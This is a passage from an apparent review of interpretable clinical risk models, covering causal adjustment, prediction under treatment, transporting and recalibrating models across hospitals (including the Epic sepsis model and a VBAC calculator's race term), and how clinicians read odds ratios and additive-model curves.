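The next step is to draw the causal diagram from medical knowledge, before fitting any model. The diagram determines the adjustment set, the predictors the model needs so that treated and untreated patients are comparable. According to Arnold and colleagues, this set must block all confounding paths, leave the causal paths open, and not open any new path through a collider. The data can contradict a diagram, for instance when two variables it treats as unrelated are correlated, but several diagrams usually fit the same data.

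Patients of every relevant kind must also have some chance of getting each treatment, a condition that epidemiologists call positivity. The invented hospital violates positivity because it sends all its asthma patients to intensive care, so no method could recover the 20% risk from its records alone. The variables in the adjustment set should also describe the patient before treatment starts.

When researchers at their workshops objected that nobody can draw a perfect diagram, Van Cauwenberg and colleagues replied that an imperfect one at least shows readers what the analysis assumes, and that sensitivity analyses can estimate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the result. These are fair reasons to draw a diagram, but they don't make the resulting estimate reliable. When a wrong answer could harm patients, a randomized trial is much safer, because chance alone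 decides who gets the treatment.

### Networks trained on trial data

A randomized trial can justify a causal reading of one coefficient in an interpretable network. In *Outcome prediction and individualized treatment effect estimation*, Herzog, Bühler and colleagues (2025) trained semi-structured networks on the brain scans and clinical data of 449 stroke patients from the MR CLEAN trial. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care with or without treatment through an artery, such as mechanical removal of the clot (thrombectomy). Among the treated patients, 33.3% had a good outcome (at most slight disability after three months), compared with 19.3% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.09.

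Only the treatment was assigned at random, so only its coefficient has this protection. In the same patients, 35% of smokers had a good outcome, compared with 22% of non-smokers. Smoking before a stroke is unlikely to improve recovery. The smokers may have been younger, since patients with good outcomes were younger on average.

The trial also did not make the predictions for individual patients precise. The model uses the same odds ratio for everyone, so the predicted benefit varies only with baseline risk. A statistic for how well the model ranks patients by benefit was about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and its confidence interval included 0.5. The average predicted benefit was about 7 percentage points lower than the 14 points observed. This gap is about half the observed benefit, though the paper describes it as close to zero and its confidence interval includes zero.

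### Causal networks for observational data

Without a trial, a causal reading of a coefficient has to rely on a causal diagram. Sick and Dürr (2025), in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, build the diagram into the network. Each variable gets its own small model, whose inputs are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The modeler chooses whether to represent each arrow with an unrestricted network, a curve or an ordinary coefficient $\beta$, which still gives an odds ratio.

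To simulate a treatment, the user deletes the arrows that point to it in the diagram, sets it to "yes" or "no", and lets the model generate the outcomes. This answers a causal question only if the diagram is correct and there are no unmeasured confounders. In simulations that met both conditions, the estimated coefficients were close to the true ones, for instance −0.21 for a true value of −0.2.

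Sick and Dürr write that $e^{\beta}$ gives the effect of an intervention even if the intervention also changes other causes of the outcome. This is correct only for the direct effect. If smoking affects death both directly and through respiratory disease, its coefficient in the model for death leaves out the effect through respiratory disease. The total effect has to come from the simulation.

*Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on stroke patients from five European centres. The raw figures show strong confounding by indication, which arises when doctors choose a treatment based on how ill the patient is.

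| Patients | Good outcome with thrombectomy | Good outcome without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,803 patients from the centres | 52.6% | 60.7% | 0.72 |
| The 1,275 with more severe strokes | 47.6% | 39.6% | 1.39 |
| MR CLEAN trial | 32.6% | 19.1% | 2.05 |
| Model's prediction for the trial patients | 49.1% | 38.3% | 1.55 |

In the first row, thrombectomy looks harmful. Doctors had mostly used it for severe strokes, and the treated patients had a median severity score of 14, compared with 5 for the others. The researchers trained their model on the 1,275 patients in the second row, adjusting for age, severity and earlier disability. The model predicted an average benefit of 10.8 percentage points for the trial's patients. The trial's own estimate was 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 21.9.

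Comparing a causal model with a trial is the right test, and few models are tested this way. But this result is weaker than it looks, because restricting the data to severe strokes had already produced a benefit of 8 points before any modelling, and the trial's interval is wide enough to include that as well. The predicted risks were also too far off for a doctor to use them to tell a patient what to expect. The model predicted a good outcome for 38.3% of untreated patients, twice the observed share, but the paper calls the predictions slightly over-optimistic.

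### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Clinicians often need two risks for the same patient, one with the treatment and one without. Estimating both is called prediction under intervention. For the asthma patient in the invented example, a model that does this would estimate a risk of 20% under usual care and 5% in intensive care.

Most risk scores estimate neither a patient's risk with treatment nor their risk without it. British guidelines, for example, recommend considering a statin if QRISK puts a person's ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10%. For that decision, the doctor needs the risk without a statin. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that this is hard to estimate even from people who took no statin when the study began, because some start later and their outcomes then reflect the drug. If the drug works, the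 score is too low for a patient who stays untreated.

Users sometimes try to estimate a patient's risk after treatment by replacing the current blood pressure in the model with the pressure they expect treatment to achieve. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand, describes this practice as widespread and unlikely to give accurate answers. The coefficient for blood pressure comes from comparing different people, and someone whose pressure is naturally 130 may have healthier arteries than someone who needs tablets to reach 130. A readable network makes such editing especially tempting because the user can see how each change affects the predicted risk.

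Several methods estimate the two risks properly. The simplest, g-computation, takes the averaging procedure described earlier for marginal effects and applies it to the treatment, but the model must contain a valid adjustment set. Another gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely for someone like them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* says that trial data are ideal for such models, and that observational data can be used after proper adjustment for confounders.

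A more modest option is to show which treatments the prediction assumes. Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, trained a network on 18,335 intensive care stays to predict death together with 13 common treatments. Two men in their early eighties had similarly low predicted risks of death after heart bypass surgery, but one was much more likely to be predicted to need a transfusion and drugs to support his blood pressure. His predicted risk was low on the assumption that he would get them. Seeing both predictions would warn a doctor not to withhold treatment just because the risk is low, but the network does not estimate the risk without treatment.

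Some uses of a risk model don't require testing whether its coefficients are causal. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful, arguing that such models aim only to predict an outcome. They are right about uses such as planning staff or telling a patient what to expect under usual care. A prediction can also guide treatment if the treatment's effect is estimated from another source. For example, a hospital could combine a patient's predicted risk of a clot with a trial's odds ratio for a blood thinner. The predicted risk should be the risk without the drug, and the odds ratio should be conditional on predictors similar to the model's.

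### When the model changes the treatment

Once doctors act on a model, it affects the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit.

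With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: the model selects patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| C-statistic | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the C-statistic improves because the two groups are now further apart. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' calculations, harmful policies could raise the C-statistic by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Conversely, if doctors successfully treat the patients whom a model flags as high-risk, fewer of them have the event and the C-statistic can fall. A hospital that monitors only the C-statistic might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

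Calibration is more informative here. The model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of these patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no predictor, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it did not change outcomes. That means either treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect.

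A harmful model can look well calibrated. Most calibration studies use data from before the model guided any treatment, when its predictions were correct. If the hospital later notices the error and recalibrates, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% of them will survive. The model will again be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital will still be withholding the treatment that would have helped these patients.

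An average over all patients can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the patients in the invented pneumonia example have asthma, and the model's low predictions lead doctors to give them usual care. Their risk of death rises from 5% to 20%, but the risk among all patients rises only from 9.75% to 10.5%. In a hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients, that is about 105 deaths instead of the predicted 97 or 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calibration curve might not reveal the problem either, because in a model with many predictors the asthma patients would be spread among other patients with similar predicted risks.

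Hospitals should therefore monitor treatments and outcomes in important patient groups, as well as the accuracy of the predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction can still mislead, because other things change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors or care teams access to the model. If patients do better with the doctors or teams that have it, the model is helping, regardless of any change in its C-statistic.

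## Using the model in another hospital or patient group

A model can also fail without changing anyone's treatment if a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in the training data. Several kinds of change can affect the coefficients as well as the intercept, so the odds ratios may not carry over. The common view that the hospital only needs to adjust the intercept is right for one kind of change.

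### What can differ

| What differs at the new hospital | Example | Intercept | Coefficients or curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequency alone | The disease is rarer, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it | Fails | Hold |
| Patient mix | Fewer patients have the main risk factor | Holds, if the model is right for every kind of patient | Hold, on the same condition |
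| Measurement and coding | The laboratory uses another method, or the hospital defines the outcome differently | Usually fails | Can fail |
| Treatment policy | Doctors send different patients to intensive care | Usually fails | Fail for predictors that influence treatment |
| Relation between predictor and outcome | A new virus variant is more dangerous for young adults | Usually fails | Fail for that predictor |

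The condition on patient mix matters because a model can fit some patients better than others. If a straight line for age fits well from 40 to 70 but badly above 80, the error is barely noticeable at a hospital with few very old patients but serious at one with many. Marginal odds ratios change with the mix even when the model is perfect. Remiro-Azócar (2022) makes this point for treatment effects in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*. In the earlier example, the marginal odds ratio would be 2.3 instead of 2.1 if a tenth of the patients, rather than half, were at high risk.

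The effect of a measurement change depends on the design of the model. Suppose a new laboratory's creatinine readings are always 0.2 mg/dL too high. In a logistic regression with one coefficient $\beta$ for creatinine, this adds $0.2\beta$ to every patient's log-odds, so a new intercept corrects it. In an additive network, the error is large where the creatinine curve is steep and zero where it is flat, so correcting it requires shifting the whole curve 0.2 mg/dL to the right. A new intercept also fails to correct INNER if creatinine is its main predictor $X$, because the error is $0.2\,b(Z)$, which differs between patients.

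### When a new intercept is enough

Let $\pi$ be the event frequency, or prevalence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event for a patient with predictors $x$ are

$$\text{odds}(x) = \frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction compares how common such patients are among people who have the event and among people who don't. If patients with the event look the same in both hospitals, and patients without it do too, this fraction is the same in both. Only the second fraction changes, so

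$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{new}}(x) = \text{log-odds}_{\text{old}}(x) + \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $\text{logit}(\pi) = \ln\big(\pi/(1-\pi)\big)$. Every patient's log-odds move by the same amount, and every coefficient stays the same. The correction for balanced training data uses the same arithmetic.

If the prevalence falls from 10% to 3%, the shift in log odds is $-3.48 - (-2.20) = -1.28$, which multiplies all odds by 0.28. A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.070, so the new risk is about 6.5%.

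The condition does not hold if the event is rarer because fewer patients have its risk factors. The invented figures below compare two new hospitals, both with a prevalence of 3%. The model has one yes-or-no predictor.

| | Original hospital | New hospital, condition holds | New hospital, fewer patients with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the factor | 800 of 1,800 | 738 of 1,800 | 100 of 1,800 |
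| Patients who have the event | 180 | 54 | 54 |
| Share with the factor among patients who have the event | 89% | 89% | 37% |
| True risk with the factor | 20% | 6.5% | 20% |
| True risk without the factor | 2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Correct shift in log-odds | | −1.28 | 0 |
| C-statistic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

In the last column, the original model is already correct, and applying the shift would make it predict about 16 events when 54 occur. Both new hospitals have the same prevalence, so prevalence alone is not enough to choose the right correction. Fitting the calibration intercept to local patients' outcomes is safer, and would give about 0 at the hospital in the last column and about −1.28 at the other. The same caution applies to the note-snippet model, whose intercept is easy to reset to a local prevalence.

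The C-statistic falls from 0.75 to 0.66 in the last column, even though every prediction is correct, because most patients there have the same risk and are hard to rank. A lower C-statistic at a new hospital therefore does not prove that the coefficients are wrong.

### A heart transplant network tested abroad

The additive network in *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* estimates the risk of death within a year from nine predictors, including donor age and how long the heart went without blood. The researchers trained it on the 45,927 of 81,327 eligible US patients who had transplants in 1994–2013. They tested it on later US patients, two European registries and 14 patients at a hospital in Nanchang, China. The paper's text and main results table give different C-statistics.

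| Test patients | Number | C-statistic in the text | C-statistic in the table | Calibration slope in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019–2024 | 15,200 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 1.02 |
| Eurotransplant | 3,061 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.91 |
| Scandiatransplant | 1,546 | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.87 |
| Nanchang | 14 | 0.821 | 0.804 | 0.95 |

On either set of figures, the network ranked European patients by risk less accurately than American ones, but still usefully. The slopes are below 1, which suggests that its odds ratios are slightly too large for Europe. The largest is 7.20, for patients who needed ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Adjusting for a slope of 0.87 would reduce it to 5.6. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the slopes, so they could be below 1 by chance.

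A European hospital could not tell from the paper whether to raise or lower the model's predictions. The calibration intercepts of −0.08 and −0.12 mean that the predicted risks were too high on average, but the ratios of expected to observed deaths, 0.94 and 0.91, mean that they were too low.

The classification results raise a more serious doubt about the model's calibration. For the US test patients, the paper reports that 80% of classifications were correct, with a precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) of 0.82 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.80. If the event is death, these figures are consistent only if about half the patients died, but the paper describes death as relatively rare. The researchers balanced the training data with SMOTE, and they may have balanced the test data too. In that case, the good calibration would not apply to real patients.

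The ECMO coefficient is also the most sensitive to changes in treatment policy. Only 275 patients (0.6%) in the training data had ECMO, compared with 2.4% in 2019–2024. If doctors now use it for patients who are less ill, its odds ratio should fall.

The Nanchang results cannot support the paper's claim of good performance there. An accuracy of 0.80 is impossible with 14 patients, since 11 correct classifications give 0.79 and 12 give 0.86. Counting pairs among 14 patients cannot produce a C-statistic of 0.821 or 0.804 either, however many died. The reported 95% interval for the C-statistic, 0.762 to 0.880, is also too narrow. A standard formula gives roughly 0.6 to 1 even with seven deaths and seven survivors, the most informative split.

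Data from 14 patients can show that a hospital records all nine predictors in a usable form and that the predictions are not absurd, but the sample is too small to estimate even the local death rate precisely. If two of the 14 died, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 2% to 43%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Simple, established methods can also fail at new hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis warning model based on logistic regression. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported C-statistics between 0.76 and 0.83.

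*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a C-statistic of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap came from how the two groups defined the outcome. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and took the time a clinician intervened as its onset. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after the clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because Epic was answering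 a different question.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of sepsis cases and would then miss more. A new intercept would not have helped either, because it does not change how the model ranks patients by risk.

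Results also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled C-statistic of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of the included studies, the C-statistic ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the share of patients with sepsis from 4% to 12%. The two hospitals with the most sepsis had the lowest C-statistics. Differences in patient mix could explain some of this variation, but a C-statistic of 0.54 is barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

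Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which uses decision trees and lets each hospital retune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its C-statistic was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. The old model had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues consider one reason for its poor performance. The coefficient for such an order depends on how early a hospital's doctors suspect infection.

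All four systems had retuned the new model before using it, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design. Even after retuning, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The C-statistic also depends on whether a study counts stays or individual scores. At Michigan, it was 0.82 when each stay counted once, but 0.75 when every score counted separately and the outcome was sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validations count by patient. A hospital comparing its results with published ones should check which method the study used.

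As of August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

### Race in the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

A coefficient for race raises the question of whether an association found in one set of hospitals should affect decisions elsewhere. A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth. If the attempt fails, the resulting caesarean is riskier than a planned one, so she needs to know her chance of success. In 2007, a network of US academic hospitals published a calculator that estimates this chance.

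In *Does Information Available at Admission for Delivery Improve Prediction*, Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2009) used 9,616 births from 1999 to 2002 to extend the calculator with facts known when labour begins, such as cervical dilation. Compared with white women and those of other backgrounds, the odds ratio for success was 0.47 for Latina women and 0.63 for African-American women. If a white woman had a 70% chance of success, an otherwise similar Latina woman would have a 52% chance and an African-American woman a 60% chance.

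These coefficients measured a difference in outcomes at 19 hospitals around 2000, among women with the same values for the other predictors, but did not show its cause. Obstetricians decide when to end a labour, so the difference could partly reflect their decisions. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) argues that race stood in for social conditions such as access to care, and that the calculator made the effects of those conditions look biological.

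Some clinics used the result as a cutoff. For *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients. One clinician described a policy of performing a caesarean whenever the score was below 63%. One patient, with a Hispanic mother and a white father, had a score of 40% when recorded as Hispanic and 56% when recorded as white.

*Applying a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (2020) studied 567 Latina women in Los Angeles and found that the calculator greatly underestimated their chances of a vaginal birth.

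| Predicted chance of success | Women | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 95 | 65.3% |
| 35% to 65% | 256 | 84.4% |
| Above 65% | 216 | 91.7% |

The ethnicity term can explain only part of this error. For a woman with a predicted chance of 35%, removing the term gives 53%, which is still below the 65.3% observed in her group. Guidance from 2014 allowed longer labours, which may have raised success rates for everyone. Because the study included only Latina women, a wrong ethnicity coefficient and a wrong intercept would each shift all predictions equally on the log-odds scale, so the data cannot separate the two errors.

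The network removed race and ethnicity from its model in 2021. In *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) built the new version from the same registry, with treated high blood pressure among the predictors. Its C-statistic was 0.75, the same as that of the earlier model with race. In *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Using Information at Admission for Delivery*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) then published a version without race for use at admission.

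The argument for keeping race as a predictor is that predictions can be inaccurate within each group even when the C-statistic is unchanged. Suppose that, among women alike on all other predictors, 77% of white women and 67% of Black women succeed, and one in five women is Black. A calibrated model without race gives them all 75%, which is 2 points too low for white women and 8 points too high for Black women. Leaving out race would then do the most harm to Black women, whom it was meant to protect, because some might attempt a labour they would otherwise have declined.

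National figures suggest that this could be happening. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found success rates after the revision of 67.0% for Black women, 75.0% for Hispanic women and 77.2% for white women. Compared with white women, the odds ratio is 0.60 for Black women, close to the old coefficient of 0.63, and 0.89 for Hispanic women, far from the old 0.47. These ratios aren't adjusted for the other predictors, so they can't show whether the new calculator is miscalibrated, but they suggest that the old coefficient for Hispanic women would now be badly wrong.

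Hikade and colleagues also found no change after the revision in how many women attempted a vaginal birth, in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the old calculator reduced attempts among minority patients. Their interviews show how this could happen at particular clinics, but 31 patients are too few to measure an effect on attempts.

A hospital can compare predicted and actual success rates in each group. If the model without race is clearly wrong for one group, the best remedy is to find and add the predictors that race stands in for. If the hospital can't find them, there is a reasonable case for adding a race term estimated from recent local data, provided that patients can see its effect and no clinic uses the score to refuse them a choice.

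### A procedure for the receiving hospital

1. Check that local records define the outcome and every predictor as the training data did, including units and timing.
2. Run the model silently, without showing the predictions to clinicians, until enough patients have had the event. If the event is rare, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events is roughly ±20% with 100 events and ±10% with 400.
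3. Fit the calibration intercept, slope and curve to all patients. Then compare observed and predicted events in each important group, with intervals.
4. Make the smallest update that corrects the errors.
5. Test the updated model on later patients.
6. Keep monitoring it after clinicians start to use it.

In step 3, suppose the model predicts 30 events in a group and 42 occur. The ratio of observed to predicted events is 1.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.9, so the model probably underestimates risk in this group. If it predicts 3 events and 5 occur, the ratio is 1.7, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.9. This result is compatible with both good calibration and a serious error, so the hospital should report the group's calibration as unknown. With 20 groups, about one interval will exclude 1 by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

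Wong and colleagues compared C-statistics by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. Comparing C-statistics between groups is not enough, because they can be similar even if all the predicted risks for one group are a third too low.

The right update depends on the error:

| Finding | Update | Effect on the odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
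| The odds are wrong by a similar factor for all patients | New intercept | None |
| The slope is not 1 | New intercept and slope | The slope multiplies every log odds ratio |
| The error follows one predictor, for example after a change of laboratory method | Refit that coefficient or curve and keep the rest fixed | Only that predictor's odds ratios change |
| The errors follow many predictors | Refit the whole model | All of them can change |

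In an INNER model, the second update multiplies both $a(Z)$ and $b(Z)$ by the slope and then adds the new intercept.

Few hospitals have enough patients to refit a network from scratch. A compromise is to start from the old weights and penalize changes to them, so that they change only where the local data clearly support it. The builder then has to repeat the stability tests, because the new odds ratios may depend on a few local patients.

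Monitoring should cover the inputs as well as the outcomes. A sudden jump in average creatinine or in missing values can reveal a coding change within days. Calibration takes longer to assess. Suppose a hospital expects 10 deaths a month and the true risk rises by 30%. Thirteen deaths in one month could easily be due to chance, but 156 deaths in a year, instead of the expected 120, would be unlikely to be.

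The model can also influence the data that the hospital uses to monitor it. Sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depends on those orders. A patient could therefore meet the definition partly because of a false alert. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common after the new model's introduction as before, which is reassuring, but the alerts could still have changed which patients were counted.

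Each update also needs a version number and a date. Otherwise, a clinician may take an odds ratio or threshold from the original paper and apply it to an updated model that no longer uses it.

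## Showing the model to clinicians

A well-validated model can still do harm if the people who use it misread its output. Researchers have tested how well doctors read odds ratios and curves, and whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The results suggest that doctors should see risks instead of odds ratios, and that a hospital can't count on clinicians to catch a faulty model at the bedside.

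### How well doctors read odds ratios

Windish, Huot and Green gave 277 internal medicine residents in Connecticut a multiple-choice test in 2006 for *Medicine Residents' Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature*. None of the 20 questions required a calculation. About 82% of the residents correctly interpreted a relative risk, but only 39% correctly interpreted an unadjusted odds ratio and 37% an adjusted one, the kind a risk model produces. Third-year residents averaged 38% on the whole test, compared with 46% for those just starting.

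People who publish research do somewhat better. *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses* (Mavros, Alexiou and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 315 authors of biomedical papers, of whom 51% interpreted an odds ratio correctly and 71% a risk ratio. The gap is only weak evidence that odds ratios are harder to interpret, because the two questions differed in other ways. The odds ratio was 0.61 for being cured by a new drug, so anyone who assumed that a ratio below 1 favours the drug got it wrong. The risk ratio was for kidney damage, and respondents only had to notice that its confidence interval included 1. A risk ratio of 0.61 for cure might have misled just as many people. This suggests that a display should name the event beside every number.

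Published papers also misread odds ratios as risk ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites two reviews that found this mistake, one in 26% of obstetrics and gynaecology studies and the other in 23% of obesity studies.

Asking doctors whether they understand odds ratios is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Awareness, attitudes, barriers, and knowledge about evidence-based medicine among family physicians*, a Croatian survey, 56% said they had at least a basic understanding of odds ratios, which probably overstates how many did. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* describes a study in which 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but only one could define any of them when interviewed.

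Relative numbers can distort doctors' decisions even when the doctors understand them. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. When the drug was described as cutting her risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it, but only 18% did when it was described as raising her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions mean that the risk falls from 2% to 1%. The second isn't neutral either, since 98% and 99% look almost the same, so a display should give both the number of patients who have the event and the number who don't.

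### Reading the curves of an additive model

An additive network gives its odds ratios as curves, which doctors may find easier to understand. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, using a tree-based model that predicts death in hospital from intensive care records. Twelve doctors in Münster, Germany, watched a ten-minute video and then reviewed eight of the model's 68 risk functions: four curves, each for one predictor, and four heat maps, each for a pair of predictors. The researchers had chosen half of the eight functions because they contradicted medical knowledge.

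For each function, the doctors judged whether a few statements were true, such as that a breathing rate of around 20 carried the lowest risk. They were right 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. Heat maps were about as easy to read as curves.

This is fairly good evidence that doctors can read the shape of a curve after very little training. It doesn't show that they know what the curve means for a patient, because the vertical axis was in log-odds and no question asked for a probability. The axis may also have been mislabeled. The questionnaire gave its units as "log10-odds", on which a difference of 0.3 doubles the odds. But the paper equates the model's base value of −2.48 with a risk of 7.7%, which is true only for natural logarithms, where a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35. A doctor who converted the log-odds correctly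 according to the label could therefore have got the wrong odds ratio.

The doctors also said whether they would keep each function in the model, but they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most functions and would have treated the output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

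Several doctors complained about curves that fluctuated with small changes in the predictor. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) measured how hard such plots are to read, using 57 online participants and 144 plots. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86% of the variation in average reported mental effort. Participants rated effort and not accuracy, and the plots had no medical labels, so the result may not fully apply to doctors. It is still a reason to prefer smooth curves, unless the data support a real jump at a treatment cutoff.

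A model with fewer curves is also easier for people to review. Hegselmann and colleagues limited their model to 34 predictors for this reason, and its C-statistic was 0.850. A version with 714 predictors reached 0.872, but that is too many curves for people to check.

### Replacing the log-odds with a straight line

Even people who build models professionally struggle with log-odds. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues studied 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Each participant saw the coefficients of two small models, an ordinary logistic regression and a linearized version of it, and predicted how the output would change when one predictor changed.

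Participants predicted the direction of the change slightly more accurately with the linearized model than with the logistic model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the advantage was 23 to 50 points. With the logistic model, the most common answer about size was "don't know".

The study's design may explain part of this gap. The participants saw some worked examples, but nobody told them that one set of coefficients was on the log-odds scale, so they had to guess the formula as well as apply it. A clinician who knows that a number is an odds ratio has an easier task, but would still have to convert it into a change in risk.

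A linearized additive model avoids the conversion. Let $s$ be the log-odds from a trained logistic or additive model. The linearized version replaces the usual S-shaped formula with a straight line:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{5.2}$$

The approximation sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Dervovic and colleagues prove that, for a logistic regression, no other approximation made of three straight pieces has a smaller squared error. The model needs no retraining. Dividing any coefficient by 5.2 gives the approximate change in risk for one more unit of the predictor, whatever the patient's starting risk, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. In the opioid example, the coefficient for pain is 0.27, so each point of pain adds about 5.2 percentage points of risk. The exact increase for that patient ranges from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points along the pain scale,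 so the approximation is tolerable there.

The trouble starts at low risks. The line reaches zero when $s = -2.6$, which corresponds to a risk of about 7%.

| Risk from the logistic formula | Risk from the linearized model |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% |
| 7.7% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 50% |

Among Lee and colleagues' surgical patients, 0.8% died in hospital. A linearized version of a calibrated model would give most such patients a risk of exactly zero, and a patient with a 6% risk would look the same as one with a 0.1% risk. A predictor that doubled the odds would often appear to have no effect.

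Dervovic and colleagues tested their method on credit and bankruptcy data, where it lowered the C-statistic by about 0.003 at most. But on some of the lending data, about 80% of the predictions from the linearized additive models were exactly 0 or 1. They suggest two remedies. One is to set a small minimum for the predicted risk, but then all the low-risk patients would get the same prediction. The other is to make the line less steep so that it covers a wider range of risks, but if it reached zero at a risk of 0.7% instead of 7%, a patient with a risk of 7% would get a prediction of about 24%.

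Software can convert odds to risk exactly for each patient, so hospitals don't need the approximation. If a predictor doubles the odds for someone, the screen can show their risk rising from 0.8% to 1.6%.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

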